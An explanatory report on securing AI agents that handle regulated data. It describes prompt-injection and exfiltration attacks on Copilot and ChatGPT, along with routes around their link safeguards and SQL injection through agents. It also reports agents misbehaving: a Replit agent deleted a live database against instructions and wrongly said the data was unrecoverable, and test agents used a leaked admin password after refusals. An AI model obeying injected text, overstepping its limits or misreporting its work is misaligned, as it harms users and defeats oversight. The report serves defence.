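In both of those attacks, the instructions arrived in a message or file and the data left through a web address. The security company Varonis showed that instructions can also arrive through a web address. Many AI services accept a question in the query string, so a link can open the assistant with the question already filled in. If the assistant runs that text immediately, whoever wrote the link can give it instructions with the authority of the person who clicks. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reported a flaw of this type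 in ChatGPT.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, that started with a single click on a link to Microsoft's real website and continued after the victim closed the chat. Copilot could remove private data from an outgoing web request, but this safeguard covered only the first request. Later instructions came from the attacker's server, so nobody could tell from the link alone what the attack would collect. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of events mentioned in past chats. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* dates Varonis's report to August 2025 and Microsoft's patch to January 2026.

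Reprompt did not affect the business version of Copilot, but Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack that did. Copilot's enterprise search treated the search text in a link as instructions. After one click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's software made such images harmless only after Copilot had finished its reply, but the browser displayed the reply as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, an approved host, and Bing's image search then contacted the attacker's server.

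SearchLeak could expose anything the victim could reach through Copilot, including calendars, shared files and e-mails containing one-time security codes, which could help an attacker enter other accounts. Tools that block suspicious links gave little protection because the link led to a real Microsoft site. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5, well below EchoLeak, partly because the victim had to click the link. The advisory states that Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw and that customers had nothing to install.

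Varonis published a third Copilot attack, *CoSnitch*, in August 2026. It is again a one-click attack on Copilot Personal, but it also reaches the user's connected mail, calendar and files. In one test, Copilot retrieved an e-mail containing a password in plain text.

### Did anyone use these flaws?

| Disclosure | What the user had to do | Time from report to fix | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
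| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a related question | About four months | Microsoft reported none |
| ZombieAgent | Ask about the inbox, or share a file | 81 days | Radware reported only demonstrations |
| Reprompt | Click one link | About five months | Varonis reported only demonstrations |
| SearchLeak | Click one link | Report date not published | Microsoft reported none |
| CoSnitch | Click one link | About eight months | Varonis knew of none |

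Some secondary accounts suggest that attackers have already stolen data this way. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, states that thefts had occurred. An AI system wrote that text, and Radware's technical account describes no theft from a real victim. A Radware executive said in the announcement that attackers were "already exploiting" a blind spot in AI agents, but he named no case, and the company classes the remark as a forward-looking statement. The monitor's entry on SearchLeak, OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), likewise describes a flaw that allowed attackers to steal data, but Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited.

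The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. Customers would have had trouble noticing these attacks, since the requests either left from the provider's servers or looked like normal traffic to Microsoft. The providers have the best records, but they also have a reason to play the problem down. The companies that found the flaws sell security products, so they have a reason to play it up. Both sides agree that the flaws existed, since Microsoft and OpenAI fixed them, but it is much less certain how often criminals used them in the months before the fixes.

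### Searches that leak without an attacker

An agent can send private data to an outside company while doing exactly what its user wants. When the booking agent looks for a specialist, it has the patient's record in its context. Detailed searches usually bring better results, so the agent may search for the diagnosis and the patient's age and town, and perhaps the patient's name. Nothing in the search tool discourages this, because it accepts a patient's name as readily as a hospital's. The search company then has the data, and because search engines commonly put the query in the web address, so does any proxy or analytics service that records the address. The clinic may have broken the law by disclosing it.

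Leaving out a patient's name does not always make a search anonymous. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a clinic with 40,000 patients would expect about four cases. A search that included the disease, the clinic's town and the patient's age might fit only one of them. Separate searches can also help identify a patient when combined. If one contains a street name and the next a drug, the search company may be able to link them because they came from the same connection within a minute.

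OpenAI's rate of about 4% for GPT-6 Astra covers every kind of disclosure, so it does not show how often searches leak data. A clinic would learn more about its own risk by giving the agent a few hundred bookings for invented patients and comparing every outgoing query with the invented records. If the agent sent out a name or diagnosis in 6 of 200 bookings, the rate would be 3%, or about three disclosures a day for a clinic with 100 daily bookings. A person should also read a sample of the queries, because an exact-word comparison would miss some disclosures. For example, an agent might write "sugar disease" for diabetes.

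The HTTP standard advises websites to transform users' data before building an address from it, or to let through only common values that are not sensitive. The clinic could replace the agent's free-text search box with a form that accepts a medical specialty from a fixed list and the name of a town. The agent could then search for "cardiology" and "Leeds" but could not add a patient's name. The form would be too coarse for some rare diseases, so staff would have to do those searches.

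### Approved destinations

An organisation can give its agent a list of approved websites and block everything else. Browsers have a similar control, called a content security policy, that lets a website restrict where its pages load images from. A list of approved sites stops the simplest leaks, in which the agent sends data straight to an attacker's server.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past a list of approved hosts because a host on the list could be made to contact other addresses. The list Ravia published in 2025 had more than two dozen entries, several of which covered every site under a Microsoft domain. It already included Bing, a year before Varonis reported that Bing could pass data on. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by then, but another approved service could leak data in a similar way. Varonis therefore advises organisations to review their lists for any host that fetches addresses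 supplied by users.

A short list of approved sites is easier to review. The booking agent needs only a few hospital websites, and the clinic could approve individual pages instead of whole sites. An approved hospital will still receive whatever the agent puts into the address. To reduce this risk, the clinic can have its software remove the query string, or it can store the full addresses and let the agent choose only the name of a hospital.

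### Blocking images and links

Software can block images in an agent's replies until the user agrees to load them, or it can remove outside images and links altogether. This prevents leaks through the user's browser, but users lose some useful pictures and references. The software also has to detect every form that a link can take, which Copilot's filter failed to do in EchoLeak, and it has to act before the browser displays anything. After SearchLeak, Varonis recommended treating a reply as untrusted while it is still arriving.

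Blocking images does not stop leaks from an agent that opens pages itself. Radware tried a version of ZombieAgent that relied on images in the user's browser and found it less reliable and easier to block than the version that ran on OpenAI's servers.

### OpenAI's checks on links

OpenAI has changed its rules for opening links several times. In July 2025 it told Tenable that it had improved its link check and added protection against questions that submit themselves. According to Radware, it also barred ChatGPT from changing or adding to an address before opening it, even on request. This should have stopped attackers from getting ChatGPT to attach private data to a link.

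Radware found that the choice of address could carry information. An attacker can supply many complete addresses in advance, then reconstruct the data from server records of which ones ChatGPT opens and in what order. This doesn't break the rule against altering addresses, because ChatGPT opens each one exactly as supplied. The leak is slow and takes many requests, which defenders can look for. Limiting the number of pages an agent may open per task would restrict how much data could escape this way.

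*Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT from opening links found in e-mails, except for some well-known ones. The exception makes sense because an attacker is unlikely to control a page that was already well known, or to have prepared it for one victim. The restriction will also block some harmless links, such as a new page that a hospital sends to a single patient. It limits only which pages the agent opens, so the agent can still encounter malicious instructions in a comment or review on a well-known page.

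### Inspecting outgoing requests

A clinic could also send all of its agent's web traffic through software that looks for patient names, identity numbers and diagnoses. This should catch many accidental leaks, because a careless agent isn't trying to disguise the data. It will also raise false alarms, since names such as Grant and Rose are ordinary words too. If the software stores the full web addresses it examines, it creates another copy of the data, as audit logs do.

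Deliberate theft is harder to catch. In CoSnitch, Copilot encoded the stolen text before sending it, so a filter checking for passwords or names would have found only apparently random characters. Varonis adds that the request otherwise looked like any other page request from Copilot. The clinic could block long or random-looking addresses, but many legitimate sites use them. Reprompt shows that inspection must also cover every request, including repeats. If an agent runs on a provider's servers, the customer cannot inspect its traffic and depends on the provider to do it.

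Another control is to have the agent finish its web lookups before it reads private data. Before opening any patient's record, the booking agent could look up what the hospital asks patients to bring. Once private data is in the context, the software could switch off web access for the rest of the task. An injected instruction on the hospital's page might still influence the agent, but the agent could no longer send the record out through a web address. The agent's e-mail tool would still need a separate restriction, and any task that alternates between records and web pages would have to be split into parts.

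## What goes wrong when an agent sends a badly formed database query?

The booking agent gets patient records from the database by writing a query, which determines how much private data enters its context and could leak from there. A badly formed query can cover too many records, put an attacker's text into a command, or delete data. If the query fails, the error message can also show an attacker how the database is organised.

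### From a request to a query

SQL databases don't accept requests in ordinary language, so a model has to translate them. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, describe how this works in Langchain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software:

1. The software builds a prompt from the user's question, a description of the database's tables and columns, and some standing instructions.
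2. The model writes an SQL query.
3. The software extracts the query and runs it on the database.
4. The software adds the returned rows to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

A simple Langchain chatbot runs one query per question, while a Langchain agent can run several, which lets it answer harder questions. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes an extra first step in which the model classifies the question so that the software can send it to the right database.

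The database runs the agent's SQL query without involving the model, just as it would run a query from any other program. It checks the syntax and the account's permissions, then returns the rows. It never receives the user's original request, so it cannot check whether the query matches that request.

### One missing line

Suppose a receptionist asks the clinic's agent when patient 1842 is next due to come in. A correct query would be:

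```sql
SELECT name, phone, next_appointment
FROM patients
WHERE patient_id = 1842;
```

The first line lists the columns to return, the second names the table, and the third filters for one patient, so the query returns one row. If the model leaves out the third line, the query returns 40,000. The database raises no error because both versions are valid, and the clinic might have a good reason to list every patient, such as announcing a change of address.

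The receptionist might not notice either, because the agent could find patient 1842 among the 40,000 rows and give the right answer. But everyone else's name and phone number would also be in the agent's context.

A query's filter can also be too loose. If the agent searches by surname, it may retrieve every patient called Khan. A query that combines two tables needs a condition that matches their rows, such as each patient with that patient's own appointments. Without this condition, the database would pair every patient with every appointment. If the clinic had 40,000 patients and 100,000 appointments on file, the result would have 4 billion rows.

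A badly formed query can make a system unusable without exposing any data. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately got data analysis agents to issue resource-intensive queries. In one test, the agent joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a condition for matching their rows, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes.

### Access to the wrong records

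In May 2025, the project-management company Asana launched a server that let AI assistants query its customers' projects. According to Nudge Security, Asana found a bug on 4 June that may have shown users data from other organisations. The data could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug lasted a month.

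The fault was in Asana's software, so a more careful model would not have prevented the incident. No outside attacker was involved. In an e-mail quoted by UpGuard, Asana told customers that it had taken the server down at once and fixed its code. It also advised them to delete any data that did not belong to them.

Many organisations create a similar risk by connecting an agent to the database through one shared account. Wang and colleagues point out that the database then cannot identify the user behind each query, so it cannot apply that user's limits.

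In 2025, General Analysis demonstrated an attack that used an account with too much access. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a developer who asks Cursor, an AI coding tool, to list the latest support tickets from a database hosted by Supabase. An attacker, writing as a customer, has put instructions in one of the tickets. The agent follows them, reads private data and writes it into the ticket's text, where the attacker can see it.

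Supabase offers row-level security, a database feature that limits which rows each account can use. Willison notes that the agent's account bypassed it. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objects that row-level security remained fully enforced, but acknowledges that the agent had higher privileges in this case. Both claims can be true because the agent's account was exempt from rules that still applied to everyone else. Supabase also says that no customer has reported a leak of this kind.

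The agent used only tools that the developer had approved. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, published in May 2026, calls this pattern "return-to-tool", because the injected text turns an agent's authorised tools against the person it works for.

Queries that are harmless individually can also reveal protected data when combined. Suppose the clinic lets an agent report totals but no individual diagnoses. A user asks how many patients have a certain disease, then asks for the total excluding one small village. If the answers are 12 and 11, one person in the village has the disease, and a neighbour may be able to guess who. Wang and colleagues tested whether a series of permitted queries could reconstruct protected records. They succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on four open-source agents, 12% on Google's BigQuery agent and none on Databricks' agent. To prevent this, software has to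 track what each user has already learned.

### SQL injection through an agent

SQL injection, in which a database runs untrusted text as a command, can also happen through an agent. According to *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026), the underlying weakness is usually in software that accepts the model's output without checking it, and the model gives the attacker a way to reach that software. The attacker may not need to know SQL, because the model can translate a plain request into a harmful command.

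Pedro and colleagues were the first to study this problem, using a mock job-advertising website where the chatbot's account could read and change every table. They tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and repeated each one 30 times. Six succeeded every time. The other succeeded every time against the simple chatbot and 60% of the time against the agent. Some attacks went through the chat window, while others used text hidden in a database record, which took effect when an innocent user asked a related question.

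Newer measurements show a more varied picture. Wang and colleagues planted SQL in places such as table cells and column descriptions, then checked whether agents copied it into their own queries. They ran one open-source agent with four different models:

| System | Success rate of planted SQL |
|---|---:|
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% |
| DB-GPT with Sonnet 4.6 | 44% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% |
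| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% |
| BigQuery's agent | 24% |
| Databricks' agent | 0% |

Each figure rests on only 25 attempts, so 24% means six successes, and small differences mean little. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The 2023 figures are not directly comparable, because most of those attacks were made directly through the chat window. A low rate does not always indicate a good defence. One open-source agent in the study did well on many tests mainly because it often failed to connect to the database.

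Databricks' agent blocked nearly every attempt to make it break its rules, often citing the relevant policy, but it was much easier to mislead. When the attackers supplied a document that contradicted the database, the agent gave the attackers' figure in 80% of tests. An attacker might, for example, plant a file containing an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The resulting query is valid and contains no injected SQL, but it returns the wrong answer.

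### The Lilli flaw

Ordinary SQL injection also affects the software around AI systems. The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal AI platform called Lilli, which staff use to search documents and discuss client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published in March 2026, describes how the security company's AI agent got into Lilli's database in two hours without a password.

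Lilli offered more than 200 functions to other programs, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches. Its developers had correctly kept the values in each search separate from the SQL command, but they had inserted the field names directly into it, so an attacker could put SQL into a field name. CodeWall's agent noticed that the field names it sent came back in error messages, and it worked out the structure of the query in 15 further attempts.

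According to CodeWall, the flaw gave access to 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts, and also allowed changes to the data. The same database held Lilli's standing instructions, so an attacker could have rewritten them and altered the advice consultants received.

McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it. According to The Decoder, the firm said an outside investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. That is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's account that live data and an employee's identifier appeared, unless McKinsey does not count these as client data. CodeWall's large totals refer to data it could have accessed, and it says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaw.

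D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, cautions that CodeWall did not publish the exact attack text, which limits what outsiders can confirm. He classifies the case as an application security failure because nobody had to trick Lilli's model. The AI agent was the attacker, and ordinary code produced the badly formed query.

### Destructive statements

Leaving out the filter, as in the clinic's query, would do more damage in a command that changes data. If the agent tried to move patient 1842 to Monday without the filter, it would move all 40,000 patients, and the command would again be valid. SQL also has commands that delete rows, empty a table or remove the table itself.

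In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software companies. No attacker was involved. The agent saw empty query results and responded with destructive commands, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything, including in eleven warnings written in capital letters. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records.

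Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test and live databases. Replit's documentation now describes them as running on different infrastructure.

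Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how often such mistakes cause permanent data loss. They gave small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards, such as freeing disk space or clearing out test data, on nine database systems with their standard settings. The agents permanently destroyed protected data in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, and in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra. Agents made destructive mistakes on Cassandra too, but it automatically saves a copy of a table before emptying or removing it.

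These rates are more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how often a modern agent will delete something. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task made this likely because its instructions were to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. The models were also far weaker than the leading ones.

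The agents' own reports did not reliably show the damage. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent gave no usable report of what it had done, usually because it had reached its step limit. The clinic should therefore check the database itself to see what changed.

### Revealing error messages

When a query fails, the database usually returns an error message with the reason. The message may name the table or column that caused the problem, or repeat part of the command. This helps a programmer fix a mistake, but it can also reveal the database's structure to an attacker, as it did in Lilli.

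Attackers also need to know the database's structure. In 2025, Park built a test agent called Pandora at the security company Trend Micro and connected it to a sample database with restricted employee records. The simulated attacker first learned how the tables were organised, including the name of the employee table, and then tried to read from that table.

An agent often uses the error message from a failed query to correct the query, so hiding every error would make it less useful. But an agent that receives the full message may repeat it to whoever is asking. The clinic could give the agent a description of the few tables it may use, return a short error code when a query fails, and keep the full message in a protected log.

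### Which cases involved an attacker?

| Case | What failed | Attacker | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | Written limits on restricted tables | Trend Micro, testing its own agent | None |
| Lilli | Separation of field names from SQL | CodeWall's AI agent | McKinsey found no access to client data |
| Supabase | Limits on the agent's account | General Analysis, in a demonstration | No customer reported a leak |
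| Asana | Separation between customers | None | Possible exposure of about 1,000 customers' data |
| Replit | Separation of test and live data | None | Live data deleted, then recovered |

All three attackers were security researchers, and the only two cases that went wrong outside a test, Asana and Replit, were accidents. A clinic therefore needs controls that work even when there is no malicious text to detect. These cases don't show that accidents are more common than attacks, because criminals, unlike researchers, generally don't publish their successes.

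### Separating values from commands

The standard remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query, in which the clinic's command would have a placeholder for the patient's number. If an attacker puts SQL in the placeholder, the database treats it as a patient number and finds no match.

This protects only what fills the gaps. Lilli's developers had used it for values but not for field names, and databases generally do not accept a column's name as a value. The usual solution is to check the name against a fixed list and reject any name that is not on it.

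The method also depends on a programmer having written the command. When the model writes it, nothing separates trusted SQL from untrusted SQL, because all of it comes from the model. The clinic's query without its filter contains no value, so the method has nothing to protect. If the agent asks for patient 1824 instead of 1842, the database will handle the number safely and return the wrong person's record.

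### Why instructions to the model are not enforcement

In Langchain, the model had standing instructions to request only the columns it needed and to limit the number of rows. Pedro and colleagues added explicit bans on changing data or reading other users' records, but their attacks got past both the standing instructions and the bans. Pandora's instructions also prohibited access to restricted tables, but Park's simulated attacker got around them by repeating a false story about what the user was allowed to see.

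In a related approach, Supabase wrapped query results in warnings for the model to ignore any commands inside them, and experimented with using other models to detect dangerous content. It found that this reduced the risk but did not remove it.

Instructions can also fail in normal use. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) gave models questions along with the asker's access rules. The benchmark has 21,502 cases across 53 databases. Many models that scored well without access rules did much worse with them, because they wrote queries that the rules prohibited. Some correctly reasoned that a request was not allowed but wrote the query anyway. Further training and worked examples had little effect.

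Instructions make a bad query less likely, but everything else in the model's context also influences what it writes. The database checks permissions on every query, and the result is the same whatever the context contains. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) draws the same contrast between a model's free-form output and a database's fixed checks. Instructions are still useful because an agent that follows them wastes less time on queries that the database refuses.

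### Read-only and restricted accounts

A read-only account lets the agent retrieve data but not change it, so a destructive command fails regardless of why the agent sent it. This would have prevented the deletion at Replit and the last step of the Supabase demonstration, in which the agent wrote private data into the ticket. But Supabase warns that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode, because an agent may have other ways to reveal what it reads. For example, the clinic's agent could send the data by e-mail.

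The database can also limit which columns an account may read. If the booking agent's account can read only names, phone numbers and appointments, a missing filter will expose 40,000 phone numbers but no test results.

A booking agent has to change appointments, so the clinic can't make it fully read-only. Kaya and colleagues tested accounts that followed the database makers' advice on least privilege. The accounts mostly prevented agents from removing whole tables but usually still let them delete rows. On four of the systems, the accounts made almost no difference to the loss of original data. Much of that loss came from instructions, planted in the data by the researchers, to do the kind of deletion the accounts allowed. The clinic could avoid this by letting the agent change only the appointment column.

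Restricting an agent's database account can also fail if the agent can read the password to a more privileged account. The same researchers left an administrator's password in an application table. Agents read and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database refused a command.

To recover from accidents that still get through, the clinic needs backups that the agent cannot touch. Kaya and colleagues ran scripted mistakes on four databases in separate tests without a model, and the database makers' minimum backup set-ups reversed every loss of protected data.

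### Row limits that the database enforces

Row-level security most directly addresses the missing filter. The clinic's software passes the current patient's ID, 1842, to the database, which then limits every query to that patient. If the agent queries all patients, it gets one row, and if it queries patient 1824 by mistake, it gets none.

The software has to set the patient's number itself, because an agent that could choose the number could be tricked into choosing another patient's. When a receptionist has a patient's record open, the software can take the number from that record. For an e-mail, it could look up the number by the sender's address, although families often share an address and anyone can forge one. The rule must also apply to the agent's account, which was exempt in the Supabase demonstration.

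Agents can misread results that the database has filtered. If a manager asks how many patients cancelled today, the agent may count the one row it can see and report a single cancellation. Fei and Yang note that some databases hide restricted results without raising an error, which makes these mistakes hard to trace. The clinic could give managers a separate reporting account that returns totals.

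Customers can also limit which databases an agent can reach. Supabase warns in its documentation that its agent server can reach every project in a customer's organisation unless the customer restricts it to one. More generally, it advises customers to keep agents away from live data and let them work on test copies. That suits programmers, but not a booking agent, which needs access to real appointments.

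### Pre-approved queries

The clinic could also stop the agent from writing SQL. Its developers would write a few queries, such as "find this patient's next appointment" and "list free slots on this date", and the agent would choose one and fill in the details. Every query would include the filter, the agent could not run destructive commands, and parameterised queries would work properly again because a programmer would have written the command.

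*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers then have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a serious problem for an analyst's agent, which may get a new kind of question every hour. It matters less for a booking agent, because a handful of queries should cover most of a receptionist's work and staff can handle the rest.

Pre-approved queries do not guarantee that the agent picks the right patient, so they work best with row-level security, which can catch a wrong patient number.

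### Row caps and checks on commands

A row cap limits how many rows a query can return. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that translates questions into SQL, applies such limits in the tool that runs its queries. With a cap of ten, the clinic's faulty query would expose ten patients instead of 40,000. An attacker could still collect all the records with 4,000 queries, so the system should also limit the total number of rows returned during a task.

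A cap on the number of rows returned has little effect on totals, since a count of every patient with a disease fits in one row. It also doesn't always reduce the database's work. If a query has to sort 4 billion combinations before it can return the first ten, the database may still stop responding. A time limit on each query addresses this problem.

Software can also inspect each command before the database runs it. AgentNLQ blocks commands that change data. *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions against fixed rules, gives example rules. One prohibits removing or emptying a table, and another requires a filter in every command that deletes or updates rows. The second rule would catch an update that moved every patient to Monday, but not one with the wrong filter, such as an update that moved every patient called Khan.

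The clinic can catch many of those mistakes by counting the affected rows. Most SQL databases let software make a change provisionally and then cancel it. Moving one patient's appointment should change one row, so if the count is 300, the software can cancel the change.

Some systems ask a person to approve each query instead. Supabase recommends this but warns that users get tired of approving queries. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this as impractical because the number of approvals grows with every question and every step the agent takes. A receptionist who had to approve several hundred queries a day would soon stop reading them, and a missing third line is easy to overlook. The clinic could keep approval for rare, risky actions, such as cancelling a doctor's whole day of appointments.

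## When does an agent's handling of regulated data break the rules?

The receptionist asked the booking agent about one patient, but the agent's query lacked a filter and loaded 40,000 patients' names and phone numbers into its context. No attacker took part and no outsider saw the data, but the clinic may already have broken data protection law. Regulated data is information that must be handled according to law or binding industry rules, such as personal, health or payment-card data. These rules cover how much data an organisation uses, who receives it and what the organisation does after a mistake, so an organisation can break them even when all its security controls work.

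The law generally requires reasonable security, so a well-protected clinic can lose a record to a new kind of attack without breaking its duty to protect the data. It may still have to notify the regulator and the patient, and missing the deadline to do so is a separate violation.

Many reported breaches have no outside cause. AEPD's *Informe brechas enero 2026* (2026), a monthly report from Spain's data protection agency, covers 204 notifications that organisations submitted through its online form. The organisations reported an external origin in 140 of these notifications, but not in the other 64.

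### What the rules require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data in the European Union, and the United Kingdom has kept a very similar law. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to suppliers that handle health information for them. PCI DSS is a security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that accept their cards.

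Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Processing includes reading, so a query that retrieves too much can break the rule even if nobody uses the extra rows. Article 5 also requires the organisation to keep the data accurate and to be able to show that it complies.

Article 28 covers processors, the companies that process data on behalf of a controller. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which for patients' records is the clinic. The clinic must have a contract with each processor that limits the processor to the clinic's documented instructions, and a processor needs the clinic's permission to bring in another one. Article 32 requires controllers and processors to have security that suits the risk, taking into account the cost and the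 available technology.

HIPAA's equivalent of data minimisation is the "minimum necessary" standard, under which a clinic must make reasonable efforts to use or disclose only the health information that the purpose requires. The standard does not apply when the clinic sends information to another healthcare provider for treatment, so the agent could send a hospital a patient's full referral. The agent must still follow the standard when it uses the clinic's own database.

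PCI DSS requires a business to restrict card data to the people and software accounts that need it for their work. If the clinic gave the booking agent unnecessary access to stored card numbers, the clinic would fail this requirement before the agent read any of them. The standard also prohibits keeping a card's security code after the bank has approved a payment. If a patient e-mailed a card number and code to the booking inbox, the agent could easily break this rule by copying both into its memory.

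The rules also differ on whom an organisation must notify, and when:

| Rule | When notice is due | Who must receive it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Breach likely to cause a high risk to people | People affected | Without undue delay |
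| HIPAA | Breach of unsecured health information | People affected | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| HIPAA | Same, with 500 or more people affected | US health department | Same as for the people affected |
| HIPAA | Same, with fewer than 500 affected | US health department | Within 60 days of the end of the calendar year |
| PCI DSS | Incident involving card data | Card companies and the clinic's bank | Set by their own rules |

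Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes accidental loss and disclosure as well as theft. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach includes weekends, and European regulators count it from when the organisation is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. If the organisation cannot establish all the facts in time, it can report what it knows and add the rest later.

### The Spanish guidance on agents

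AEPD's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026) is an 81-page guide for organisations that process personal data with AI agents. The agency also published it in English as *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The guide explains how the GDPR applies to agents and does not add new duties. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, it came out on 18 February 2026 and may reflect the views of other European regulators. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* notes that the EU's data protection supervisor and the UK and Turkish authorities have also published papers on agents.

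The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data and advises organisations to start by imagining people doing the same work. In its example, an agent notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, buys tickets and sends the employee the plans. A clerk or a travel agency would need the same data and contact the same services, so the legal analysis starts with the same questions. The organisation then considers what the agent does differently. By this reasoning, if a receptionist isn't allowed to type a patient's name into a public search engine, the clinic can't have its agent do it either.

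An agent's calls to outside services are easy to miss. The AEPD describes calls to internet tools as de facto "partial outputs" of the system. These outputs are not meant for the user, so the user and the organisation may not notice that they contain personal data. For example, a receptionist might see only a one-line appointment confirmation after the agent has contacted five outside services, any of which could have received the patient's name.

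### What role does each outside service have?

The AEPD does not treat every outside service alike. The service's role depends on what data it receives and whether it acts on the organisation's behalf. Applied to the clinic, the categories look like this:

| What the agent does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up a hospital's opening hours without identifying anyone | None under data protection law |
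| Has a general leaflet translated by a service that keeps a history for each receptionist | Processor |
| Has an outside language model summarise a patient's letter | Processor |
| Retrieves a person's details from a public register | Separate controller |
| Sends the cost of a patient's care to an insurer | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on a supplier's platform | The supplier is a processor |

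The guide gives the example of an insurer, which makes its own decisions about the data it receives and so does not act as the clinic's processor. The clinic needs a legal basis for sending the insurer the data, but not an Article 28 contract. It does need one with the company that summarises the letter, because that company works on the clinic's behalf.

apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026) reports on the guide under a headline that gives legal weight to every call. The AEPD's position is narrower. It warns that calls may contain personal data, but looking up opening hours without identifying anyone does not give the hospital's website any role under data protection law.

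The categories are harder to apply when the agent chooses its own services. A clinic might sign a contract with one translation company, but the agent might switch to another because the first company's site is slow. The second company would then be processing patients' data without a contract. The AEPD expects the controller to document where data goes and to establish the role of each recipient. To make this manageable, it suggests a catalogue of approved services and checks on the data in each call.

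Even an approved service can cause problems later. The AEPD notes that internet companies often change their terms without the customer's agreement, so an organisation has to keep reviewing them for as long as it uses the agent. A service may also use the data for its own purposes, such as training a language model. The agent might accept new terms or give consent on a user's behalf, which the AEPD says it should not do without some control. The booking agent could do this by clicking "accept" to get past a notice on a hospital's website.

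The clinic must tell patients and staff if the agent passes their data to new recipients. Any transfer outside the EU needs its own legal safeguards. The AEPD says that whether using an agent requires a formal data protection impact assessment depends on the processing and the type of agent. The clinic would almost certainly need one, since the GDPR requires it for large-scale processing of health data.

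### Minimisation at every step

The AEPD applies minimisation to each step of a task as well as to the task as a whole. For example, an agent that answers e-mail may need to check a draft's grammar and then send it. The grammar check does not require the recipient's name, while sending the message requires the name but no analysis of the text. An agent that keeps everything in a single context would have the name and the text at both steps. The clinic could use separate software for each step and give it only the data it needs.

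Long-term memory raises a similar problem. In another of the AEPD's examples, an agent handles customer complaints and stores past cases to improve its answers. The organisation has to ask whether it needs to keep customers' personal data for this, and whether it has a legal basis for using one customer's data in another's case. The booking agent could remember that a certain hospital requires a referral letter without remembering which patient it learned this from. If the agent stores patients' details, the clinic has to be able to find a patient's data when they ask to see, correct or delete it.

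The AEPD also sees ways for agents to improve privacy, depending on how they are designed. When an agent contacts outside websites on employees' behalf, those sites may no longer be able to track each employee with cookies. An agent could also handle sensitive details that a task requires without showing them to staff.

### The "Rule of 2"

As a minimum safeguard, the AEPD recommends a rule that browser developers introduced in 2021 and others later adapted for agents. An agent may have at most two of these abilities without further restrictions:

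1. It can process input that may contain an attack.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It can take action automatically.

The booking agent answers e-mail with all three abilities and no restrictions, which the AEPD gives as an example of what an organisation should not allow.

The clinic would have to give up one of the three abilities. It could have staff approve every action the agent takes after reading an outside message, or keep patient records away from the agent that handles the inbox. It could also accept only input if it can guarantee the input's integrity and safety, but this is impractical for an inbox that receives messages from the public.

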